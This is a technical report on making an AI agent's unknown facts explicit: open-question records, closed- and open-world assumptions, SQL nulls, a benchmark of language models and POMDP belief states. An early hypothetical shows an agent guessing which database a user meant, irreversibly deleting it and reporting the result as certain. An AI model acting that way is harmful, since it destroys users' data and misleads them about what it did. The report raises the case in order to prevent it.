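# Representing Known Unknowns as First-Class Objects in AI Agent Planning

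## What it means to keep an unknown explicit

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The agent, the program that does the planning, rarely has every fact it needs. It can guess a missing fact and continue, or it can record it as a separate question, with possible answers, that other parts of the system can find and someone can eventually answer. Logicians, planning researchers and software engineers developed ways to represent such questions long before anyone built agents on large language models (LLMs). Designers of LLM agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result, now face the same problem.

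Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the old staging database". (Engineers use a staging database to test changes before release.) The agent finds two databases on the server, A and B, that fit the description. Nobody has told it whether either has a backup.

The agent may pick A, perhaps because A came first in the listing or has the earlier creation date. It then deletes A and reports that it has deleted the old staging database, in the same words it would have used if there had been only one candidate. If the user meant B, the mistake is discovered only when somebody looks for A, and without a backup the data is permanently lost.

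Before it deletes a database, an agent can write down two open questions, which database the user means and whether a backup of it exists. It can still query the backup system or draft the delete command, since neither depends on the answers. If the rest of the system respects the entries, the agent can't run the command until the questions are resolved. Writing them down doesn't make the agent any less ignorant, but it leaves a record that others can inspect.

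### Known unknowns and their neighbours

A known unknown is a fact that the agent lacks but can state as a question. Several other conditions look similar to an outside observer because they can all lead to the same mistake, such as deleting the wrong database.

An agent with a false belief doesn't know that it lacks a fact. Suppose it believes that a nightly job backs up A, but an engineer switched the job off last month. The agent has no question to write down because it thinks it already knows the answer. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2025) separates this kind of error from uncertainty. It argues that a low uncertainty score is no safeguard when the agent's picture of the task is wrong, since the score only measures confidence within that picture.

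An assumption is a value the agent acts on even though nothing has established it. The agent can make an assumption about a known unknown and still keep the question open. For example, it may assume that no backup exists and make one to be safe, without recording the absence of a backup as a fact. A silent guess is harmful because "the user means A" is stored among the agent's facts with nothing to mark it as a guess. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a debate system that avoids this by storing assumptions and evidence as separate types of record. The paper argues that without a separate type for evidence, a claim backed by an outside source would be indistinguishable from one that rests on the agent's own unverified commitments.

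The agent also doesn't know whether the network connection will drop halfway through the deletion, but there may be nobody to ask and nothing to look up. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of chance aleatoric uncertainty, in contrast to epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce. The distinction doesn't fully settle which gaps the agent should record. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that the standard definitions contradict each other even in toy cases. Suppose a learner has narrowed some yes-or-no process down to two candidates, "always yes" and "always no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if measured by how far the candidates disagree, but close to the minimum if measured by how many candidates remain. The backup question also has two opposing candidate answers, and the agent can record both without deciding which measure is right.

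Whether an uncertainty is reducible also depends on whether the agent can ask the user about it. If a system can only read the request, the ambiguity in "the old staging database" is irreducible, but a system that can reply can resolve it with one question. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that in such exchanges, which uncertainties count as reducible becomes partly subjective. A more practical test is whether the agent can name a source that could answer. The type of uncertainty helps identify that source. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs ambiguity in a request with clarification, and uncertainty about a fact with retrieval or deferral. In the example, the agent would ask the user which database they mean and query the backup system about the backup.

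Finally, there are unknowns that nobody has thought to ask about. Suppose a finance report reads from A every Monday, but neither the user nor the agent has thought to check whether anything else uses the database. The agent has no record of this unknown because nobody has raised the question. Kaur and colleagues classify existing agents by which kinds of unknowns they handle, and mark LLM agents that plan and use tools as handling known unknowns but not unknown unknowns. They complain that current designs lack "a first-class representation of what is missing". An open-question record addresses at most part of that complaint, because someone still has to think of the question.

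Logics of awareness make this limit exact. Schipper's survey *Awareness* (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In the version that Fagin and Halpern proposed in 1988, each agent has a set of situations it considers possible and a set of statements it is aware of. It explicitly knows a statement only if the statement is true in all those situations and belongs to the second set. Modica and Rustichini instead define awareness through knowledge. An agent is aware of φ if it knows φ or knows that it does not know φ, in symbols Aφ = Kφ ∨ K¬Kφ. The second case becomes a known unknown if we add that the agent doesn't know φ to be false either. Under this definition, the agent that wrongly believes in the nightly backup counts as unaware of it, even though it is relying on it. The agent doesn't know that the backup exists, because there is no backup,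 and it doesn't know that it doesn't know. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) extends the 1988 logic so that an agent can know there is something it is unaware of without knowing what. A physician who refers a patient to an oncologist is in that position. The database agent could likewise hold that there may be reasons to keep A that it hasn't thought of, which is a reason for caution but doesn't give it a list of possible answers.

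### Planners, language-model agents and the text log

A classical planner is a program that takes a description of the current state, a goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold for it to work, and effects, which are the facts it changes. For "delete database A", a careful designer might list two preconditions, that the user means A and that a backup of A exists. The effect is that A is gone. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, with each action's preconditions true when it is taken. If the state description doesn't mention a precondition, the result depends on whether the planner treats missing facts as false or as unknown.

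An LLM agent chooses its actions differently, by calling a large language model in a loop. The model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The loop puts the instruction into a log and has the model propose an action, then runs the action, appends the result and calls the model again with the longer log. In the simplest design, which *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls flat ReAct after a method from 2022, the model picks each action from the feedback so far and never writes a plan. Among designs that do have a plan, *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes agents in which the model writes the steps itself from agents in which it translates the task into a formal planning language so that a conventional planner can search for the steps.

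The same paper distinguishes conservative planning, which uses only facts the agent has observed, from aggressive planning, which runs all the way to the goal. An aggressive plan for the staging database would include the delete command from the start, while a conservative plan would stop before it. Stopping is safer, but the agent still has no record of why it stopped, because it leaves the unknown fact out of its description without marking it as missing.

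After the first step of the example, the log contains the instruction and a listing that includes A and B. The unknown is only implicit in these two lines. A reader who compares them will see that one description has two candidates, but neither line states this, so the model has to infer it again at every call. Once the model has written "I will delete A", the next call receives that sentence as part of the history, with the same status as the listing.

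In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) put the point formally. A history h of actions and observations supports a belief b(h) about the hidden facts, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. The model receives only a text, φ(h). Two histories can support the same belief (b(h) = b(h′)) but produce different texts, and the model may well act differently as a result. If the order of a listing means nothing, a listing with B above A carries the same information about the user's intention as one with A above B, yet the order could change which database the model chooses. Chattopadhayay and Halder concede that the belief is a function of the history, so an agent with the full log has, in principle, everything it needs. But they object that the model must recover the belief from raw text on every call, which it does unreliably, and that the program cuts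 or summarises a log too long for the model's input.

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing to look for something it has already found. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated household that observes a knife on the table, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and sets off to search. They note that ReAct-type agents infer the state of the world from the history each time and never represent it explicitly. The agent's log contained the answer to "where is a knife?", but nothing in it marked the question as closed.

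### What "first-class" means

The term "first-class" comes from programming languages. Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist, contrasted first-class and second-class objects in his 1967 lectures *Fundamental Concepts in Programming Languages*. In ALGOL, a language of the time, a program could assign a number to a variable or use it in an expression, but a procedure could appear only in a procedure call, either as the procedure to run or as a parameter. Strachey called procedures second-class citizens because "they always have to appear in person".

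Strachey gave no strict definition of "first-class", and programmers still disagree about where the line falls. For an agent's unknowns, a workable reading is that the system can store the unknown, refer to it, pass it between components, test it and update it. If the model only writes "I'm not sure which database this is" in a text log, a separate program that approves deletions has nothing to look up. If the unknown has a name, such as Q1, the delete step can carry a reference to it, and the agent can pass it to the component that sends messages to users. The approval program can check whether Q1 is still open and refuse the deletion if it is. When the user replies "B", one update changes the answer for every component that reads Q1.

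This report borrows the term "first-class" loosely, since a piece of text is already first-class in almost any modern programming language. Here, it means that a stored value represents the gap itself. *Hound* (2025), which presents a system for software security audits, uses the term in a similar way. Its hypotheses about a program are "first-class, long-lived objects", with fields including confidence, status and evidence. New evidence can move a hypothesis to "supported" or "refuted", and the system rejects it once confidence falls to 0.1 or below. A hypothesis isn't quite an open question, since it starts from one proposed answer, but both can be stored and updated in much the same way.

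### The open-question record

An open-question record is an explicit entry for a known unknown. The six fields below are a working definition, not a standard, and existing systems organize this information differently.

| Field | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which database does "the old staging database" refer to? | Does a usable backup of that database exist? |
| Possible answers | A; B; neither | Yes; no |
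| Source that could answer | The user | The backup system |
| Steps that depend on it | Delete the database | Delete the database |
| Status | Open | Open |
| Fallback assumption | None: without an answer, delete nothing | No backup exists, so make one before deleting |

The candidates include "neither" because the agent drew up the list, and the user may have a third database in mind. Q2 refers to "that database", so it seems to depend on Q1, but the agent can check the backups of A and B without waiting for an answer to Q1. If both backups exist, Q2 is answered whichever of the two the user meant. The fallbacks differ because wrongly assuming that there is no backup wastes some storage, whereas wrongly assuming that the user means A destroys data. If the agent does act on a fallback, it should change the status to "assumed" and not to "answered", or the guess will again be mistaken for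 a fact.

The field for dependent steps lets other work continue while a question is open, and shows what to revisit if an assumption turns out wrong. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, does something similar with a ledger in which every entry has a type, a status and references to the earlier entries it depends on. One of the types is "assumption", for interpretive choices and conventions. A reader can trace any conclusion back to the assumptions under it, or follow the same links forward from a rejected assumption to everything built on it.

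Other systems keep a list of what they still need to find out. The agent in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) answers questions from documents and keeps two lists from turn to turn, one of the information it still needs and one of the conclusions it considers supported. Each entry has an identifier and a status. According to the paper, the lists can contain mistakes, and a wrong conclusion can lead the agent to the wrong documents.

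*Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the record, kept as a ledger, to determine when the agent may finish. The agent answers questions that require evidence from video, audio and the web. Before it uses any tool, it breaks the question into a list of evidence needs and marks each as blocking or supplementary. After each tool call, a separate model call checks whether the result meets a need. A component with fixed rules then updates the ledger, and no other component can write to it. The ledger counts as ready only when no blocking need is open, every slot for a fact or a computation holds a verified value, and no contradiction between observations remains. If the ledger isn't ready and nothing useful is left to try, the agent reports that the evidence is insufficient.

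On a benchmark of 360 questions, this agent scored 81.4%. An agent with the same two underlying models and access to tools, but no structure for organising what the tools returned, scored 5.6%. The two set-ups differ in much besides the ledger of needs, so we can't attribute the whole gap to it. The rule about finishing has an exception. If repeated attempts to finish use up the agent's allowed revisions, it gives its best available value and marks it as forced. That seems reasonable for a quiz question, but with a delete command, the same exception would let the agent delete something based on a guess, even though the guess is marked as forced.

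## Whether a missing fact counts as false or unknown

An agent can record a question about a missing fact only if it treats the fact as unknown. Many programs treat it as false instead. For example, if they find no record of a backup, they conclude that there is no backup.

Take a small fact base for the server in the staging example. It lists two databases, A and B, and states that B has a backup and that a payroll test reads from B. It contains nothing else. The answers to some simple questions depend on the rule for reading it:

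| Question | Closed-world | Open-world | Local closed-world, with backups declared complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does B have a backup? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does A have a backup? | No | Unknown | No |
| Does anything read from A? | No | Unknown | Unknown |

Under the closed-world assumption, a fact is false if the fact base neither states it nor lets the agent derive it. Under the open-world assumption, such a fact is unknown. The local closed-world assumption applies the closed-world rule only to kinds of fact that someone has declared complete, here, facts about backups.

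Suppose the user has confirmed that they mean A. A closed-world agent concludes that A has no backup and that nothing uses it, so it makes a backup, deletes A and breaks the Monday finance report. An open-world agent treats both facts as unknown. An agent with the local rule makes the backup without asking, because the backup list is complete, but still treats whether anything reads from A as unknown.

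### Reiter's two assumptions

The names come from the logician and computer scientist Raymond Reiter, whose *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) argued that the closed-world rule suits a domain such as an airline's timetable. The database lists every flight, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, that flight doesn't go there. Formally, the rule adds "not P" to the database for every basic fact P that can't be proved from the database.

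Reiter argues for the closed-world rule mostly because it saves space. In one of his examples, a school has four teachers and three students, and its database lists four teacher–student pairs. A query for who doesn't teach student B returns teachers c and d under the closed-world rule, but nobody under the open-world rule, since no entry rules anyone out. To get c and d from an open-world system, someone would also have to enter the eight negative facts. In larger domains, the ratio of negative to positive facts is far higher. Leaving the negative facts out requires assuming that the database is complete, or in Reiter's words, "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school didn't know whether teacher a taught student C, it couldn't use the rule.

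Reiter also found that the closed-world rule can contradict itself, and his example has the same form as the question of which database the user means. Suppose the fact base contains "the user means A or the user means B". Neither option can be proved on its own, so the rule adds that the user doesn't mean A and that they don't mean B, which contradicts the original statement. Reiter proved that this never happens in a consistent Horn database, in which no clause offers a choice between two positive facts. But a known unknown with a list of possible answers is such a choice. Reiter's definitions allow an "indefinite" answer under the open-world rule, such as "c is in one city or the other", but he proved that every minimal answer under the closed-world rule is definite.

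### Why planning languages treat absence as falsity

Most classical planners represent a state as the set of facts that are true in it, and check a precondition by looking for it in the set. This is fast and simple, and it builds in the closed-world assumption, because a set of true facts can't distinguish false facts from unknown ones.

The standard planning language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), follows the same convention. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition. Any predicate (a property or relation, such as "has a backup") that the initial conditions don't state to be true is false, unless the designer declares the :open-world requirement. By default, the language also uses negation as failure, so "not P" succeeds whenever the attempt to establish P fails.

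Treating a missing fact as false can be dangerous, depending on how the designer phrases the precondition. If deleting A requires "A has a backup", a missing fact blocks the deletion, and the planner looks for an action that creates a backup. If deleting A requires "no job reads from A", a missing fact allows the deletion. The manual gives an example of a cautious precondition, a safety constraint that stops a software agent from deleting files that have no copy on tape. A file with no tape record counts as having no copy, so the agent doesn't delete it. A designer can protect the finance report in the same way by requiring a positive fact, such as "someone has confirmed that A is unused", instead of "no job reads from A".

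The :open-world requirement was never widely adopted. Green and Dolejsi, in *Requirements (PDDL 1.2)*, an online guide to the language, rate planners' support for it as "Poor/None", though they note that some offer it as a runtime option. At least one recent tool for checking plans by language models does use open-world logic. The manual itself warns that "the management takes no responsibility for the outcome" when full logical negation, which requires an open world, interacts with rules that derive new facts.

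### Completeness statements

The open-world rule has the opposite fault, because it makes almost everything unknown. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) point out in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* that a system that relies on this rule alone, and stores only positive facts, can never answer "no". If asked for winners of the Nobel Peace Prize who aren't US citizens, it has to return an empty list, because it might lack a record of any given winner's US citizenship. An agent that turned every such gap into an open question would have an endless list of questions.

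A completeness statement lets a system treat missing facts of one kind as false while leaving others unknown. Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparing the actual knowledge base, K, with an imaginary ideal one, Kⁱ, that contains every true statement in the domain. A selection condition σ picks out some of the statements, such as those naming people whom the physicist Marie Curie advised. K is complete for σ if σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ), meaning the selection gives the same result on both. Their example knowledge base lists eight people she advised. If that list is complete, the system can conclude that she didn't advise Louis de Broglie, who isn't on it. The system still can't conclude whether she won an award that the knowledge base doesn't list.

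Sometimes an agent knows how many facts there are but not what all of them are. If it knows that Curie won 37 awards and its knowledge base lists two, it can work out that 35 are missing. It can then ask which awards those are, and it will know when it has found them all.

Someone has to supply these statements, and they can be wrong. A common shortcut, the partial completeness assumption, is to assume that if a knowledge base lists at least one value for a subject and a relation, it lists them all. In the staging example, this would imply that only the payroll test reads from B, because it is the only entry listed. Other researchers have trained systems to predict completeness from several weak signals, such as how well known the subject is. According to Razniewski and colleagues, the predictions scored between 90% and 100% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, for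 every relation tested except spouses, one of ten. That may be accurate enough for deciding which entries to improve first, but it is weak justification for deleting something.

Some relations also have no clear complete list. The survey gives the example of hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks was also a hobby of his. "Reads from A" has the same problem, because an engineer who opens the database once a year may or may not count as a reader. Until someone decides, nobody can truthfully declare the list of readers complete.

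### What a software agent learns from a directory listing

An agent can also learn from its own actions that its information is complete. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner for a software agent that ran UNIX commands. The command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. If it returns paper.tex and proofs.tex, the agent learns that those files are there and that no others are. It can't store the second fact as a list of absent files, because there are infinitely many possible names.

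XII therefore keeps two stores. One holds individual facts, each marked true or false. The other holds statements of the form LCW(Φ), short for "local closed world", where Φ is a pattern such as "file f is in /tex". The statement means that every true instance of the pattern is already in the store of facts. To determine whether a fact holds, the planner first looks in the store of facts and uses the value there if it finds one. If it finds nothing, it checks whether an LCW statement covers the fact. The fact is false if one does and unknown otherwise.

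The planner also has to keep these statements up to date. If the agent knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it no longer knows that file's length, so the statement about all the lengths becomes false. Moving a file of unknown length into the directory has the same effect. Moving a file out leaves the statement true, since the agent still knows the lengths of the remaining files. XII assumes that nobody else changes the files while it works. This may not hold on a shared server, where a backup list that was complete in the morning may be incomplete later that day. The full software agent relaxed the assumption by giving its beliefs expiry times.

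Local closed-world (LCW) knowledge mainly keeps the agent from looking for the same information twice. Golden and colleagues tested an agent with and without LCW reasoning on two sets of file-handling problems. The first set had 22 problems, 13 of them solvable. With LCW, the agent examined 420 plans, executed 55 steps and took 109 seconds of processor time. Without it, the agent examined 3,707 plans, executed 724 steps and took 966 seconds, and it failed to finish eight problems within the time limit. In a typical file search, the agent without LCW ran 16 redundant listings. When a goal was impossible, it kept searching because it could never establish that it had seen everything. On the second set, where every problem had a solution, the gap was smaller, with the agent taking 94 seconds with LCW and 160 without. LCW reasoning also lets the agent carry out an instruction about "all files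 in this directory", since it can establish that it has found them all.

But an LCW statement can't have exceptions. Babaian and Schmolze's *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* describes a warehouse robot that knows every fragile item in box B. Someone moves a cup into the box, and the robot doesn't know whether the cup is fragile. The statement "I know all the fragile items in B" is now untrue, so the robot must discard it. It then no longer knows that, apart from the cup and the items it has listed as fragile, nothing in the box is fragile. Their system, PSIPLAN, can store "there are no fragile items in B, except possibly the cup". Reasoning remains tractable, taking polynomial time under reasonable limits on the statements.

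The exception is important for an agent that keeps open questions because it limits the doubt to one job. "Nothing reads from A, except possibly the finance report" leaves open only whether the finance report reads from A. With LCW alone, doubt about that job would reopen the question for every other job on the server.

### Nulls and certain answers

Company databases usually mark a gap with a null, a placeholder in a table where a value would go. A null in the column for A's last backup date could mean that A has no backup, or that a backup exists but nobody recorded when it ran. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) cites a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses of null. The most common included a value that doesn't apply, a value that exists but is unknown, no information at all, dirty data, and a known value that someone chose not to record. An agent should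 respond differently to each. For example, it should look up the date of a backup if the date is unknown, but not if the backup was never made.

In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, comparing anything with a null gives a third truth value, "unknown", which SQL treats inconsistently. A query's filter drops a row if its condition is unknown, as if the condition were false, but a constraint, a rule that the data must obey, accepts the row, as if the condition were true. So a constraint requiring a backup from the past week would accept A's missing date.

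To see what an agent needs instead, suppose the server also holds a third database, C. The agent has drafted a plan to delete one database but doesn't know which one the user means, so the plan's table of deletions has a single row containing a null. The query is which databases will remain after the deletion.

In research on incomplete data, a table with nulls stands for the set of complete tables that could result from filling them in. A valuation is one way of doing so, and *Querying Incomplete Data* (2023) defines the meaning of an incomplete database D as {v(D) | v is a valuation on D}. A certain answer is one that the query returns for every valuation. If the null could be any database on the server, no database is certain to remain. But the agent's open-question record narrows it down to A or B (assume the user has now ruled out "neither"), which leaves two valuations:

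| Database the user means | Databases that remain |
|---|---|
| A | B, C |
| B | A, C |

C appears in both rows, so it is the only certain answer. A and B are possible answers. Even before anyone has answered the question, the agent can promise that C will survive.

SQL doesn't give this result. If the query uses NOT IN to ask for databases that aren't in the table of deletions, comparing each name with the null gives "unknown", so the query returns nothing and misses C. With NOT EXISTS or EXCEPT, which are also common, it returns A, B and C, even though one of them is about to be deleted. Aref and colleagues give a similar example in which the three versions return three different results. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) cites the general finding that SQL's treatment of nulls is neither sound nor complete for certain answers, which means SQL can return answers that aren't certain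 and miss ones that are.

An ordinary null also can't show whether two gaps have the same answer. Suppose the plan first backs up the database the user means and then deletes it. With ordinary nulls, the table of backups and the table of deletions each contain one null, but nothing connects them, so the agent might back up A and delete B. Marked nulls solve this by giving each unknown a name, such as ⊥₁ or ⊥₂, which can appear in several places. If both tables contain ⊥₁, every valuation fills in the same database in both, and the plan never deletes a database that it hasn't backed up. The label Q1 does the same thing in an open-question record. *Research Directions for Principles of Data Management* (2017), a report from a workshop of database researchers, notes that many applications need at least marked nulls and that computing certain answers is usually intractable. An agent with many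 connected unknowns may therefore have to settle for an approximation.

Aref and colleagues would remove nulls from query languages. They split each table into smaller ones, so a database without a recorded backup date has no row in the table of backup dates. This avoids SQL's odd logic for nulls, but without a completeness statement or a separate record of the question, the agent can't tell whether a missing row means that there is no backup date or that the date is unknown.

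### Whether language models follow the stated rule

XII and SQL apply their rules in code, whereas a language model has to apply a rule it reads as text, if it gets one at all. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models can apply such a rule. In one scenario, a record states that Service F passed its unit tests but doesn't mention approval. A rule allows a service to go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The question is whether Service F may go into production.

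A program assigns the correct answer in three steps:

1. It applies the rules to the stated facts until they yield nothing new. If the result includes the statement in question, the answer is "true".
2. Otherwise, if the record explicitly denies the statement, the answer is "false".
3. Otherwise, the statement is missing. The answer is "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule, it is "false" if the prompt lists that predicate as complete and "unknown" if not.

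The answer for Service F is "unknown" in the open-world version and "false" in the closed-world version. It is also "false" in the local version, because permission to go into production is on that version's list of complete predicates.

The benchmark has 320 scenarios from eight domains, including hospital access and procurement. Each appears under all three rules, which makes 960 instances. In 192 core scenarios, the correct answer changes with the rule. The other 128 are controls, where the facts prove or disprove the statement, so the answer is always the same. A model passes a core scenario only if it answers all three versions correctly. This strict scoring matters because a program that ignores the stated rule and treats every missing fact the same way gets 70% of all instances right but passes no core scenarios.

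Belardinelli and colleagues ran each of six models three times, using the setting that makes their output least random. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Its last two columns cover missing facts under the local rule.

| Model | All instances | Core scenarios | Predicate complete (answer "false") | Predicate not complete (answer "unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 | 52.43 |
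| Mistral Small | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 | 31.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 | 100.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 | 100.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 | 100.00 |

The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium never treated an open predicate as closed, but they often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the predicate complete, so the correct answer was "false". Mistral Small and Llama Scout made both kinds of mistake. At a more random setting, DeepSeek Pro's overall accuracy fell by only three points, but its score on core scenarios dropped from 77.43% to 61.11%.

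Llama Maverick's near-perfect score shows that the task is solvable and makes it unlikely that the other models failed because of unclear questions or wrong labels. Maverick dates from 2025 and is older than the DeepSeek and Mistral models in the test, so newer models aren't necessarily better at this task.

Ask/Act is one of three extensions that test the same problem in settings closer to an agent's work. The model must approve a request if the statement is true, deny it if false and ask for more information if unknown. When the correct action was to deny because of a missing fact, both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information in 21% to 23% of cases, and Llama Scout did so in 46%. An agent that made this error would fill its list of open questions with ones it could already answer. The more dangerous consequence can't be seen in this test, because confusing "false"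 with "unknown" only swaps a denial and a request for more information. If an agent may delete A once it has established that nothing reads from it, wrongly treating "something reads from A" as false when it is unknown leads the agent to delete A.

SourceScope divides the evidence between a source that is complete for certain predicates and one that is only partial. In each of its 360 instances, the model must give the answer, choose the right source and classify the absence correctly. Mistral Medium gave the right answer in 91.58% of instances but got all three parts right in only 79.26%. DeepSeek Flash rarely left a question open when the source was complete (4.72% of such cases), but it treated the missing fact as false in 29.70% of the cases where the source was partial, an error it had never made in the basic test. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that was too cautious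 in one format will be too cautious in another.

ClosureShift consists of 100 three-turn conversations in which no predicate is complete in the first turn, all are in the second, and only some are in the third. In half of the conversations, the final list still includes the relevant predicate, so the answer should stay "false". Almost every model changed its answer correctly when it needed to, but some also changed it when it should have stayed "false". In those cases, Llama Scout went back to "unknown" 97.33% of the time, Mistral Small 78.67% and Mistral Medium 33.33%, while Maverick never did. In an open-question record, this mistake would reopen a question whose answer still holds.

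These percentages come from a narrow test. A script generated the scenarios from templates, with no natural variation in wording, and the models didn't use tools or act in a real environment. The study didn't test any of the strongest proprietary models, so its error rates may not apply to them. The prompt stated which rule to use and which predicates were complete, whereas an agent that queries a real backup system usually has to find out whether the returned list is complete.

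## Belief states and the questions they leave open

An agent that marks each fact as true, false or unknown can't represent how its unknowns are related. Suppose a user asks the agent to retire a database and could mean either A or B. The agent knows that B has a backup, but not whether A does or which database the user means. If people usually retire a database after its backups have stopped, then learning about A's backups also gives the agent evidence about which database the user means. A belief state can capture this relationship because it describes whole situations instead of single facts.

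In its simplest form, a belief state is the set of possible worlds that fit what the agent knows. A possible world settles every fact that the agent's model covers, so two yes-or-no unknowns give four worlds:

| World | Database the user means | Does A have a backup? |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | A | Yes |
| w2 | A | No |
| w3 | B | Yes |
| w4 | B | No |

The agent learns by ruling worlds out. If the user says "B", the agent rules out w1 and w2. If the user says "the one without a backup", only w2 remains because B has a backup, so that one remark answers both questions.

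A set of the remaining worlds doesn't distinguish likely worlds from unlikely ones. A belief state can instead be a probability distribution over those worlds. An unreliable observation can then make a world less likely without ruling it out.

### The POMDP and the Bayes update

The standard model for planning with such beliefs is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduced many AI researchers to this model from operations research. It has six parts:

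- S is the set of states, here the four worlds.
- 𝒜 is the set of actions (in script, to keep it apart from database A).
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a changes the state from s to s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

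The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but it never sees the state directly. It has a belief state b, where b(s) is the probability of state s. After it takes action a and observes o, the new belief b′ is:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over all old states s is the probability of s′ after the action, before the agent observes the result. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

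Suppose the agent runs a program that looks for a backup of A. If a backup exists, the program reports "found" with probability 0.9. If none exists, it still reports "found" with probability 0.2, because it sometimes counts an empty file. The check changes nothing on the server, so the prediction step leaves the belief as it was. The starting probabilities below are invented, and reflect the hunch that people retire databases that no longer get backups. The program reports "found":

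| World | Belief before | Probability of "found" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1: means A, backup of A | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.327 |
| w2: means A, no backup of A | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.145 |
| w3: means B, backup of A | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.491 |
| w4: means B, no backup of A | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.036 |

The products add up to 0.55, and dividing each by 0.55 gives the last column. The probability that A has a backup rises from 50% to 82%. The probability that the user means A falls from 60% to 47%, so B is now the more likely target, even though the agent has not asked the user which one they meant.

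Next, the agent makes a backup of A with a command that works 95% of the time. The prediction step moves 95% of w2's probability to w1 and 95% of w4's to w3, which raises the probability that A has a backup to 99%. Without this step, the agent would still put it at 82%. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper left the prediction step out by mistake.

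The update needs only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, because the next state depends only on the current state and the action (the Markov property). Two agents with the same belief should therefore expect the same results from any plan, even if their histories differ. This makes the belief a sufficient statistic, a summary of the agent's history that loses nothing relevant. Kaelbling and colleagues note that if the agent has computed its belief properly, no further data about the past would increase its expected reward.

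The guarantee covers only what the states describe. If they don't include whether the finance report reads from A, a log line about the report has no effect on the belief, and an agent that keeps only the belief loses that information. The single most probable state isn't a sufficient summary either. In the example, that state is w3, in which the user means B. An agent that kept only w3 would delete B with no record that the odds were nearly even.

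### How belief states grow

With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ worlds. Ten facts give 1,024 worlds, twenty give more than a million and thirty give more than a billion. A full table of T for one action has an entry for every pair of states, or about a trillion entries for twenty facts.

Choosing the best action is harder still. A plan for several steps is a tree, with an action at the top and a separate smaller plan for each observation that might follow. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and 14,348,907 four-step plans. An algorithm can discard plans that are never the best for any belief, but Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their improved exact method still became impractical beyond about 15 observations and 15 states (four yes-or-no facts make 16 states).

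Faster computers alone don't remove the difficulty. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites two classic results. For a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, so no program can solve it exactly in every case.

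Practical systems use approximations. Point-based value iteration and SARSOP work out good actions only for a representative sample of the beliefs the agent could reach. POMCP simulates possible futures at random from the current belief. QMDP assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next action, which makes it fast but gives the agent no reason to act to gather information, since it expects to have that information whatever it does.

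The belief can also be approximate. A particle filter represents it with a sample of worlds, called particles, instead of a full table. An unlikely world may get no particles, and the agent then treats it as impossible. With 50 particles drawn from the updated belief above, there is about a one in six chance that none represents w4, and the agent would then rule out w4 without any evidence against it.

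Someone also has to supply T, O and the starting probabilities. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write them as code from a task description and ten recorded runs. A particle filter then tested how well each candidate model explained the observations, and the language model revised its code. In small simulated worlds, the method performed about as well as one that had access to the hidden states during training. It did worse without information about what things in the environment meant.

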